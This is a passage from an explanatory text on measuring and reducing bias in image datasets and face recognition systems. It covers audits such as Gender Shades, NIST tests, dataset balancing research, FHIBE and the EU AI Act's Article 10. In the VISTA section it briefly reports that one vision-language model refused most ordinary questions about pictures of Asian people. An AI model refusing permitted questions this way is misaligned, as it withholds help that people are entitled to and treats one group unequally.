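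$$Z = \frac{p_{gy} - p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g,\, p_y) - p_g\,p_y}$$

The top is the excess over chance, and the bottom is the largest excess possible. Suppose that two traits each appear on 10% of faces and that 2% of faces have both. Chance would give 1%, so

$$Z = \frac{0.02 - 0.01}{0.10 - 0.01} \approx 0.11$$

When the two occur together less often than chance would predict, the denominator is instead the largest possible shortfall, $p_g\,p_y - \max(0,\, p_g + p_y - 1)$. Z therefore ranges from −1 (the greatest possible separation) to 1 (the greatest possible overlap).

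In the example, the traits appear together twice as often as chance would predict, but Z is only 0.11. If they appeared together half as often as chance would predict, on 0.5% of faces, Z would be −0.5. A reader who compared only the sizes of these numbers would think the shortfall much stronger than the excess.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found a Z of 0.42 between men and angry expressions. If men are 59% of the faces, roughly FairFace's estimate, they are about 76% of the faces labelled angry. Z was 0.19 between women and happiness. There were about a third fewer Middle Eastern women than one would expect from the numbers of women and of Middle Eastern people (Z = −0.32), a shortfall nobody would notice by browsing the images.

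To check how stable these figures were, the team drew 1,000 new samples from its own faces and recalculated Z each time. The value for angry men stayed between 0.40 and 0.43 in 95% of them. But a program had labelled the expressions, and it was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test set. If it tends to label a man's neutral face as angry, every new sample will include the same mistake. The stereotype may be in the pictures, in the program or in both, and finding out which would require people to label some of the faces independently. The team also left out groups below 1% of the dataset because Z becomes unreliable for them, so the audit provides the least information about the people most likely to be missing.

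### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known model audit, tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photo. Existing test sets had few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations with mostly dark or mostly light skin. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which they combined into "darker" and "lighter".

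The table gives the error rates from April and May 2017.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results only by gender or only by skin type would have missed the highest error rate. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but more than a third of darker-skinned women. It did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone can't explain its errors.

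Buolamwini and Gebru worried that photo quality might explain the differences, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. They repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's program made mistakes on 23.8% of the darker women and none on men or lighter women, so photo quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This result doesn't identify the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but outsiders couldn't check this because none of the companies had described its training data.

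### After the first audit

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates had fallen too. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker women.

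Public criticism probably helped, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker women for the new version of its program, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had used its own re-creation of the test and counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. Excluding uncertain answers lowers the measured error rate most for the people a program has the most trouble classifying, and in 2017 IBM's program had been least confident about darker women.

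Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) then asked in *Saving Face* whether the improvement extended to other tasks. In October 2019 they tested three companies' programs on 20 photos each of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
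| Age, to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smiling or not | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |

Microsoft and Amazon had faced public audits on gender, and their systems were now nearly perfect for everyone on that task. On age, they were about 29 points worse for darker women than for their best group. Clarifai, which had not faced an audit, still had a 19-point gap on gender. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

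Age is also harder to classify than gender. Overall accuracy on age ranged from 55% to 74%, which leaves room for large gaps between groups, while 99.94% accuracy on gender leaves almost none. But a buyer who saw only Microsoft's gender results would not have known about the gaps on age.

Error rates can also miss a bias in the set of answers a program can give. Raji and colleagues found that 74% of the names in Clarifai's celebrity recogniser were of white people, compared with 37% in Microsoft's estimated list. A test on 80 famous people can't show who is missing from a list of 10,000.

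### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that decide whether two photos show the same person. These programs can make two kinds of error. In a false match, the program decides that photos of two different people show the same person, and in a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two photos show the same person.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two errors tend to have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on photo quality, and underexposure of dark skin makes them more common. False matches occur even with excellent photos, when a program gives strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another. This can happen when the training data includes too few people from that group. Similar reasoning could help with photo labellers. Zunger attributed the 2015 error to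 contrast, while the former Google employees attributed it to too few photos, and the two causes would then produce different results in a well-designed test.

In 2019 NIST reported that most face recognition algorithms had "demographic differentials", its term for differences in accuracy between groups. The agency prefers this to "bias", which has "overloaded meanings" in different fields. Recent results still show large differentials. NIST's Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, presented one algorithm's false matches between men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country:

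| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The threshold was the same for everyone, yet the rate for Ghana was about 15 times the rate for Poland. A Polish man and a Ghanaian man matched at most about once in a million comparisons. An auditor who paired people at random would include many easy comparisons like this and get a reassuringly low average.

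These differences grow in a search. At these rates, if police compared a photo of a young Ghanaian man with photos of 10,000 other young Ghanaian men, they should expect six or seven false matches. The same search among Polish men would produce 0.4 on average. NIST cautions that some search programs don't work by repeating one-to-one comparisons, so they need separate tests.

The table describes a single algorithm, and others may have smaller gaps. But the gap doesn't date from a time when face recognition worked badly. In the same talk, Grother showed leading programs matching photos taken years later or partly in shadow to Grother's own 2004 portrait, which was stored among those of 12 million other people.

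### How many pictures an audit needs

A model audit divides its test pictures among groups, so each error rate rests on only some of them. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 5% of the pictures of one group. By the margin formula, the uncertainty is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100}} \approx 0.043 \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 4.3 percentage points with 100 pictures and 1.4 with 1,000. With 100 pictures, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 9%.

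Comparing two groups is harder still, because both error rates are uncertain. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of one group and 10% of another, with 100 pictures of each, the difference has a margin of error of 7.3 points, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance. With 1,000 pictures of each, the margin is 2.3 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gender Shades included about 270 darker women, so Microsoft's error rate of 20.8% for that group had a margin of error of 4.8 points. Chance can't reasonably explain the gap between them and lighter men. The South African check was less reliable because it included only 91 lighter people, about 27 of them women. A program that misclassified 10% of lighter women would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

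The celebrity test had 400 photos per group, but each group included only 20 people. If a program always misjudges one person's age, that alone lowers the group's accuracy by five percentage points.

Auditors who test many groups must also consider that the worst result may be partly due to chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% for each of 20 groups, and auditors test it on 100 pictures from each group. There is a 73% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 9% or more. A newspaper could then report that the model is nearly twice as bad for that group, even though the true error rate is the same for all of them. Testing that group again on new pictures would usually show whether the difference is real.

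When an audit divides people by several traits at once, even a large test set can leave few people in each group. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set from Meta with 32,000 pictures of 50,000 people, whose labels include ten skin tones, three age groups, three kinds of gender presentation and 52 occupations or activities. Crossing these gives 4,680 combinations, with an average of fewer than 11 people in each. Auditors can merge some categories, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with skin types, but the wider average may then hide a fault that affects only one narrow group.

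### Choosing the groups and the outcomes

An auditor can report only on groups that somebody has recorded. Gender Shades used two genders because the commercial programs did. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who were locked out of their accounts by a face check. A table with rows only for men and women would not show this failure. They add that making a gender classifier equally accurate for women and men doesn't make it harmless to people who fit neither label.

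One response is to look for odd behaviour first and explain it later. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six vision-language models the same neutral questions about pictures on 19 topics. They flagged a model when its answers were unusually uniform and differed from those of the other models. Human reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 flagged cases.

Some of these were refusals. One model, Phi-3.5-Vision, refused 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people, while the other models answered normally. An auditor who calculated accuracy only from answered questions would have missed this. The method can also miss a prejudice that all six models share, because none of them would stand out. The researchers also had to choose the 19 topics, so the method still depends on deciding in advance what to test.

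### Disagreement about race

To measure how far people agree about race in photos, Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to label 648 pictures and calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.654. If the eight possible labels (seven groups and "unclear") had been equally common, this would mean the two agreed on about 70% of the pictures. Disagreement was high among the white, Latino and Middle Eastern labels, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian.

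An error rate for "Latino people" partly depends on who did the labelling. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because agreement between the two human labellers and the researchers' classifier was already 0.638, almost as high as between the labellers themselves.

Auditors can record skin tone instead of race. Buolamwini and Gebru did so because skin tone varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. Gustafson and colleagues also left race out. They asked three trained annotators to choose at least two neighbouring tones for each person from a ten-tone scale, because lighting changes how skin looks and an annotator's own skin tone can affect the judgement.

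Skin tone is useful for detecting faults that involve exposure or contrast, but it is a poor substitute for race when the fault concerns race. A model could treat a South Asian man and a Black man with the same skin tone very differently. For faults that concern race, an auditor can ask people to describe their own race, or calculate the gap separately from each annotator's labels. If the gap is similar across annotators, their disagreement over individual faces is no reason to dismiss it.

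### Guessing the group with software

Many datasets record nobody's race or gender, so auditors use a program to guess. Random mistakes by that program make a gap look smaller. Suppose that a model finds 80% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women, in equal numbers, and the program gets 20% of each gender wrong. The people it calls men are then 80% men and 20% women, and the model appears to find 76% of them. For those it calls women, the figure is 64%. The true gap of 20 points has shrunk to 12. In general, if the program mislabels a share $g$ of each group at random, then

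$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2g) \times \text{true gap}$$

Real mistakes are seldom random. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) used a standard dataset of American adults and a model that predicts who has a high income. The true gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model identified was 11.5 percentage points. The researchers then treated gender as unknown and tried seven programs that guessed it from the other columns. Estimates of the gap based on these guesses ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points.

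Certain errors in predicting gender could explain why some estimates were too large. A program that predicts gender from details such as occupation may label men in typically female jobs as women. The income model may also miss high earners in those jobs, so its errors on these men would be counted as errors on women.

Choosing the program that guesses gender most accurately doesn't help much. The program that gave the worst estimate was right about gender 83.8% of the time. The one that came closest, with 12.0 points, was right 82.7% of the time, the lowest of the seven. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that without any records that contain both the true outcome and the true group, the estimate can be wrong by any amount. They recommend collecting both for a small, carefully chosen sample. Guessed labels can still give an early warning that justifies the expense of collecting this data.

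### Access and real use

Buolamwini and Gebru could test Microsoft, IBM and Face++ because those companies sold their programs to developers. Google had no public gender classifier at the time, so they couldn't include Google. Amazon doesn't publish the list of celebrities that its program can name. Outsiders can measure a model's errors without seeing inside it, but they can't connect those errors to training data that the company keeps secret.

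NIST partly solves this problem by testing developers' algorithms on photos that it doesn't release. Developers don't have to reveal how their algorithms work, and they can't tune them to the test photos. The results apply to the version a developer submitted and the threshold NIST set, but a customer may use a different version or threshold.

A customer may also use bad photos or ignore obvious contrary evidence, which a test of matching accuracy can't predict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

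The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted higher rates of false matches in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. The algorithm, the cameras or the photos on the watch list might have caused that difference. An auditor would need records from the stores to find out which.

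## What diverse and curated data can fix

When auditors find a gap between groups, developers often try to close it with "more diverse" data. That phrase can mean at least four things, and a dataset may be diverse in one sense but not in others.

### Four aims for a dataset

Suppose that 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B. In a perfect sample, 20% of the pictures of group A and 60% of the pictures of group B show a kitchen. A developer who can afford 2,000 pictures might want any of the following:

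- a dataset that mirrors the population
- equal numbers from each group
- enough pictures of each group for reliable learning, say 1,000
- no link between group and kitchens, so that the model doesn't learn one

| Dataset | Group A | Group B | Group A in kitchens | Group B in kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the population | 1,800 | 200 | 360 | 120 |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
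| True group sizes, no link with kitchens | 1,800 | 200 | 432 | 48 |
| True proportions, enough of each group | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 600 |

The model needs 1,000 pictures of group B, but the mirrored dataset has only a fifth of that. Reaching 1,000 without changing the proportions would take 10,000 pictures in total, five times the budget. Using equal numbers of pictures of each group would provide enough of group B within the budget, but 40% of the pictures would then show kitchens, compared with 24% in the population, so the model might predict kitchens too often. The link between group B and kitchens would also be as strong as before.

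In the third row, 24% of each group is in a kitchen. This dataset has the same number of people from each group and the same total number of kitchens as the mirrored dataset, but it no longer mirrors the population because the developer has removed a real link between group and being in a kitchen.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define separate measures for group sizes and for links:

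$$\text{gap in shares} = \max_k |\pi_k - p_k| \qquad \text{association} = \max_{k,r}\big|P(y_r \mid s_k{=}1) - P(y_r \mid s_k{=}0)\big|$$

Here $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of the dataset and $\pi_k$ is the share the developer wants. $P(y_r \mid s_k{=}1)$ is how common trait $r$ is inside the group, and $P(y_r \mid s_k{=}0)$ is how common it is outside. If the developer wants each group to make up half the dataset, the mirrored dataset scores 0.4 on both measures, and the dataset with equal numbers scores 0 for the gap in shares and 0.4 for the gap in how common the trait is. If the developer wants shares of 90% and 10%, the mirrored dataset has no gap in shares.

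Neither measure depends on the number of pictures. A dataset with five pictures of each group, one of which shows a kitchen, would score a perfect zero on both measures but be nearly useless for training.

### Discarding, repeating and reweighting

A developer with 1,800 pictures of group A and 200 of group B can balance them without collecting more. One method discards 1,600 pictures of group A. Another shows the model each picture of group B nine times, and a third multiplies the penalty for mistakes on group B by nine. Repeating and reweighting give the same average loss in theory, but they can produce different models because the model trains on small batches of pictures.

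*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared the three methods on pictures of birds and of celebrities. The choice of method greatly affected accuracy for the worst-served group, while average accuracy hardly changed. So a developer who says only that a dataset was "balanced" leaves out an important detail, which is the method used. All three methods are also limited because group B still has only 200 different pictures.

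### Balanced labels that left gender in the model

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested whether removing a link from the labels also removes it from a model trained on them. The study used two collections of pictures of people: COCO, with labels for objects, and imSitu, with labels for activities.

The researchers trained a program, which they called an attacker, to guess from a picture's labels alone whether it showed a man or a woman. Guessing at random would be right half the time. On COCO the attacker was right 67.7% of the time, because some objects appear more often with one gender, as plates do with women. Next they trained an image model to predict the labels, and had an attacker guess gender from the model's output. They defined amplification as

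$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

where $\lambda_M(a)$ is the attacker's accuracy when it sees the output of a model with accuracy $a$. To get $\lambda_D(a)$, the researchers added random errors to the true labels until these were no more accurate than the model, then measured how well an attacker could guess from them. A positive $\Delta$ means that the output reveals more about gender than the labels and random mistakes can explain.

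Finally, the team discarded pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with each label, and trained the model again.

| Training pictures | Men / women | Attacker sees true labels | Attacker sees model's output | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 16,225 / 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all | 14,199 / 10,102 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
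| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, often with children in the picture. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often across the collection, it will then label too many women as cooking. Because children aren't labelled, a developer would have to record which images contain them before balancing for them.

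The results are slightly better than the paper's title suggests. The attacker's accuracy on the model's output fell by seven points on COCO, but by only two on imSitu. The comparison with the labels is also uneven, because the attacker saw the model's detailed scores but only a yes or no for each true label. Some of the measured amplification may come from that extra detail.

Balancing also meant discarding 73% of the COCO training pictures, and the model's mean average precision, a standard measure of labelling quality, dropped from 58.2 to 48.2. Wang and colleagues had more success by penalising the network during training whenever a second network could predict gender from the first network's internal numbers. This cut amplification by 53–67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

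### Balancing the data behind CLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, to test the effects of balancing the training data. Each model learned from a billion image-text pairs. They balanced the data with an algorithm that adjusts it until men and women are equally common and gender is unrelated to occupation, which removed about 10% of the examples. Some models switched between the original and the balanced data partway through training.

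To test for a general preference, the team measured how much more readily a model chose "man" than "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, reasoning that it should favour neither when a picture gives no evidence of gender. Balancing the data reduced this preference, but adding more of the same data did not. The preference depended heavily on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. A developer can therefore correct an existing model with a short period of training on balanced data, but going back to ordinary data could undo the correction.

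Links between gender and occupations were harder to reduce. They weakened gradually the longer the model trained on balanced data, whether that data came first or last.

The researchers also tried to deal with indirect links, such as one from pilots to men through cockpit machinery. They removed the links between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference for "man" but made the links with occupations worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

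Balancing the data tended to make the models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching them with captions. The harm disappeared with better-filtered data and a newer model design. On one test of finding the right caption, a model trained on balanced data scored 87%, against 86% for one trained on unbalanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still conclude that balancing data is "insufficient" to make a model behave fairly when people use it.

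### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing whether missing faces cause a gap. They labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of people in 16,256 pictures, 71% of them white, and trained a program to find faces. They then left one ethnic group at a time out of the training set, keeping the number of pictures and the test the same. The table gives the share of faces that each version found.

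| Group left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Including Black faces in the training set raised the share of Black faces the program found by two or three points. That supports the former Google employees' general point that missing examples can hurt a group. But a gap of three to six points remained, and the number of training examples alone doesn't explain it. The program found 92% of Indian faces without training on any, and white faces, by far the most common, were not the easiest to find. Differences of a point may not be meaningful, since one person assigned all the labels and each figure is an average of only three training runs.

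The same experiment on sex shows that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a repair has worked. When the researchers left women out of training, their measure of disparity fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but the program hadn't improved noticeably for anyone. It found 74.5% of women's faces instead of 76.0%, which brought women closer to the men's 73%.

*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) found that models for classifying skin lesions could still be biased by skin tone after training on a balanced mix of skin types. Training a separate model for each skin-type group reduced this bias on every measure, but a clinic could use that approach only if it recorded each patient's skin type and chose the matching model.

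Where real pictures are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. *FairGen* (2026) describes a generator that makes medical images for particular demographic groups. Its images narrowed the gaps between groups without worsening results for those that already did well. Ordinary generated images, such as those from Stable Diffusion, were less reliable. They narrowed one measure of the gap from 1.61 to 0.86 on chest X-rays but widened it from 18.22 to 25.04 on skin images. A generator trained on few images of dark skin may produce more of what the dataset already had.

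Developers can sometimes shrink a gap between groups without changing the data. *FairSplit* (2026) reports an experiment on celebrity faces in which one group made up only 5% of the training set. With standard training, the share of positive cases that the model caught differed by 42.4 points between the groups. A method that changes how the model represents the pictures reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but average precision fell from 84.1 to 80.7. An adversarial method of the same broad type that had worked for Wang and colleagues barely improved on standard training in this experiment.

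All of these experiments assume the labels are correct. Rebalancing does not correct wrong labels, and Favier and colleagues warn that it can move a model further from the truth if it changes the outcome for the wrong people.

### Gemini's historical images

Developers can also push for diversity in a model's output without changing its training data. In February 2024, users found that the image generator in Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped the feature from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

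The tuning addressed a real problem. A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's appearance, and a generator that always draws a white man is repeating a skew in its data. But if the request is for a German soldier in 1943, the date and place are strong evidence of the soldier's likely appearance. A general push for variety changes both pictures in the same way, although only the doctor's needed changing.

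Better data, such as more pictures of present-day doctors and accurate captions on historical photographs, could help a generator tell these requests apart. But a crude fix could repeat Gemini's failure. If a developer balanced all pictures of soldiers by race, regardless of date, the model would learn a false history.

### Choosing sources, categories and annotators

Curation means deciding what enters a dataset, what to remove or relabel, and how to document it. ImageNet shows how much these decisions matter. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that included two of ImageNet's creators, re-examines how the dataset was built.

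The creators took their categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words built in the last century. They searched for each category on several internet search engines, and translated the search terms into other languages to get more variety. Translation evidently didn't add enough, since so many of the traceable images still came from the United States. Only about 10% of the search results fitted their category, so the creators paid online workers to pick out the ones that did.

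ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which included racial and sexual slurs. In 2009 ImageNet's creators removed the words that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many other offensive words remained. Ten years later, Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students from four countries to check all 2,832 categories of people. The students flagged slurs and words that could offend when applied to a stranger's photo, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. They judged 1,593 categories unsafe, and the team planned to remove them, along with about 600,000 pictures.

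Of the remaining 1,239 categories, the team found only 158 that a person could recognise by sight. A photo doesn't show whether someone is a philanthropist, so workers who have to choose pictures of philanthropists will rely on what they think such people look like, and the model will learn from their guesses as if they were correct.

Removing a category stops a label from appearing, as when Google removed "gorilla", but doesn't make a model better at recognising people. Most researchers used a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so cleaning up the full list would have made little difference to models trained on that version.

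Yang and colleagues planned a web tool that would filter pictures in the categories they kept to reach a chosen mix of gender, skin colour and age. Such a tool can only remove pictures, so if a category has 90 pictures of light-skinned people and 10 of dark-skinned people, an equal mix leaves 20 pictures.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit that had published the collection, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, from which it had removed 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected abuse material.

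LAION needed to remove these links, but doing so addressed a different problem. The cleaned version had about 5.5 billion links, so LAION had removed roughly one in every 2.5 million, too few to noticeably change who appears in the pictures.

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't recall the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have trained on it. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared 27 image datasets of people that researchers had used to study fairness. Seven had been withdrawn by their creators, usually without a stated reason. Xiang and colleagues add that withdrawn datasets can keep circulating inside other datasets.

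### Filters that remove some groups more often

Most large image collections rely on automatic filters because nobody can look at billions of pictures. When OpenAI prepared the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator it released in 2022, it used classifiers to remove sexual and violent images. It found that this also made the word "woman" 14% less common in the captions and "man" 6% less common. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have dropped from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses.

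OpenAI thought that the web contained more sexualised pictures of women and that the classifiers might also have been biased. It corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of pictures the filter had made less common. It could do this because it had compared the data before and after filtering.

Quality filters, such as LAION-400M's CLIP similarity threshold, can have a similar effect. In 2024, Rachel Hong and colleagues found that a CLIP-based filter excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

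Even a dataset made for fairness research can leave people out. Moussi and colleagues wanted reliable labels, so they removed every picture that contained a face their annotator couldn't place in one of four ethnic groups. They mention Native Americans as an example of people who fit none of these groups. A program could therefore fail on every Native American face and still get a perfect score on their test.

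### Face scans with and without consent

Efforts to fill a gap in a dataset can harm the people who are missing from it. In 2019 Google hired contractors to scan more dark-skinned faces to improve face recognition on Android phones. According to The New York Times, the contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing". A target for the number of dark-skinned faces doesn't specify how to collect them, and people who badly need money are the easiest to recruit.

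Sony took much more care over its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants sent in photos of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so auditors don't have to guess them. They signed consent forms that explained how their data would be used, and they can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to replace withdrawn images where it can.

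Participants received at least their local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment was 12 times that. Sony used software to paint over bystanders, number plates and credit cards, then had people check each image.

FHIBE's mix of people is very different from that of most collections. Africa accounts for 44.7% of FHIBE, compared with 3.0% of COCO, while Europe and North America together make up about 10% of FHIBE. These proportions don't closely match the world's population, but they make FHIBE useful for testing systems on people whom other test sets leave out.

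Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test eight kinds of specialised program, along with general models that answer questions about pictures. They confirmed known biases and found new ones, including worse results for older people and strong stereotypes tied to pronouns and ancestry. Dataconomy's *Sony AI launches world's first ethical bias benchmark for AI images* (2025) reports that models asked about crimes a person might have committed gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he/him/his".

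FHIBE is too small to replace web datasets such as LAION-400M, which has almost 39,000 times as many images. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and the median group has nine images, far too few for a reliable error rate. Its terms also forbid training on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. Developers can use FHIBE to find a gap, but they will mostly have to look elsewhere for the images to close it.

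### What datasheets record

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that datasets come with a datasheet, which gives answers to a standard set of questions. It covers why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what people should and shouldn't use it for.

In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) disclose that Sony asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but didn't get them. Younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented, while older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. Hutiri and Hoag still call FHIBE "demographically balanced" on the first page, so someone who reads only the introduction would miss the imbalance.

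Other answers reveal gaps that a count by ancestry would miss. Participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including California and Texas. An auditor who wants to know how a program performs on people in rural China can tell more easily from these answers than from the pictures that FHIBE won't help.

Creators document their datasets unevenly. In 2024, Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards, the pages that describe datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face. Popular datasets tended to have more complete cards. Across the collection, though, the section on considerations for using the data, where a creator would warn about bias, had the least content.

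### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices mandatory for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. According to the amended text on the European Commission's web page *Article 10*, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. Developers must also consider which groups the system will be used on and where it will operate.

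The article also requires developers to

- manage where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it
- state what they assume the data measure and represent
- examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination
- take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and how to deal with them

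The duty to state assumptions may be the most useful. A company that used medical costs as a measure of health needs would have to write down that assumption, and somebody might then question it.

"Sufficiently representative" doesn't specify which of the four aims a developer should pursue. The law doesn't require equal numbers. If a group makes up 10% of users, a developer could argue that 10% of the data is representative or that the group needs more. The reference to the system's purpose supports including enough examples for the system to work for each group, but courts and regulators haven't settled the question.

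Technical standards should eventually give developers more detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed on 8 July 2026, postpones Article 10 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

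The same regulation makes it easier to check for bias. European law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, including ethnic origin, and without such data a developer may be unable to compare groups. The AI Act already made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends this exception to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

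An app that sorts holiday photos is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 10 wouldn't cover a repeat of the 2015 mislabelling. Article 4a could allow the developer to record people's ethnic origin to test for the error, but it doesn't require this.
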